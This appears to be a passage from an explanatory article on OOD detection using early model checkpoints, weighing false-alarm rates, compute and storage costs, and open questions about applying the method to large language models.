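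A developer could use both the early checkpoint and the final model, flagging an input if either scores it as anomalous. If each wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, the combination wrongly flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Stricter thresholds for both would bring the total back to 5% but would miss some anomalies that the original thresholds caught.

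Even a real improvement can look modest in use. Suppose that 1,000 of a million inputs are OOD and that the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The detector raises 49,950 false alarms whichever checkpoint it uses. If a better checkpoint lowers FPR95 from 43% to 33%, about the gain that Unleashing Mask achieved with DenseNet-101, the detector catches 670 OOD inputs instead of 570. The extra 100 detections may be worthwhile if each miss is serious, but only about one alarm in 75 would be genuine.

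One checkpoint of a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while 50 take up 700 gigabytes. Running checkpoints is a bigger obstacle than storing them. For a classifier, running a second network of the same size doubles the computation. A gradient-based score needs a backward pass too, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about four times the original. The score also requires a separate gradient for each input, whereas ordinary batch processing adds the gradients together. Scoring each input with 25 checkpoints would take 25 extra forward passes.

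The overhead is lower for a model that writes long answers, because the detector reads the prompt only once while the deployed model generates its reply word by word. One could also store a mask over the final weights, as in the pruning variant of Unleashing Mask. At one bit per weight, the mask would take up less than one gigabyte for the seven-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues tested this variant only on image classifiers.

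An early checkpoint also lacks whatever the deployed model learned later. If a company adds a new product category to its classifier at the end of training, the old checkpoint may flag every image of that product. The same problem can arise with rare but legitimate inputs. DenseNet-101 still mislabelled nearly all of the most atypical training images at epoch 60, so a detector built from that checkpoint would probably flag many similar images, even though the final model can handle them.

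Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms. Fine-tuning can damage skills that a model had before, so the deployed model may now fail on an input that is entirely familiar to the early checkpoint. The detector would let that input through because it measures unfamiliarity relative to the early checkpoint rather than the deployed model.

The frozen RoBERTa encoder is the most convincing case for keeping an older network, at least for spotting new domains, and using it did not require choosing an epoch. A developer could start by trying the pre-trained model, which many projects already have on disk.

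### The missing tests on large language models

No known study has measured OOD detection across the checkpoints of a current large language model, and the results from image classifiers may not carry over. Most of those classifiers trained on each image dozens or hundreds of times. Pythia's pre-training is close to a single pass through its data, so its late checkpoints have not repeatedly fit the same few atypical examples. If that repetition causes OOD detection to decline late in training, a model trained in one pass may not show the decline. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for several epochs is closer to the classifier experiments, so a decline there would be less surprising.

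Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define for a model trained on much of the public web, because it has seen some text on almost every subject. Researchers would have to define OOD inputs more narrowly, such as text in a language absent from the training data or about events after its cut-off date. Pythia's public checkpoints and documented data make the language test feasible. Researchers would need several scores at each checkpoint, because average likelihood depends heavily on how predictable a text is, and a repetitive text in an unfamiliar format can still get a high likelihood.

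RL further complicates the choice of an early checkpoint. A deployed chat model has usually gone through pre-training, fine-tuning and RL, and each stage changes what a typical input looks like. The pre-trained model was trained mostly on documents, so it may flag a long exchange between a user and a software tool as unusual even when the deployed model handles thousands of them a day. A checkpoint from the start of RL would already have been trained on that format, but the o3 and Olmo experiments did not measure whether it detects dangerous or unfamiliar requests any better than the final model.
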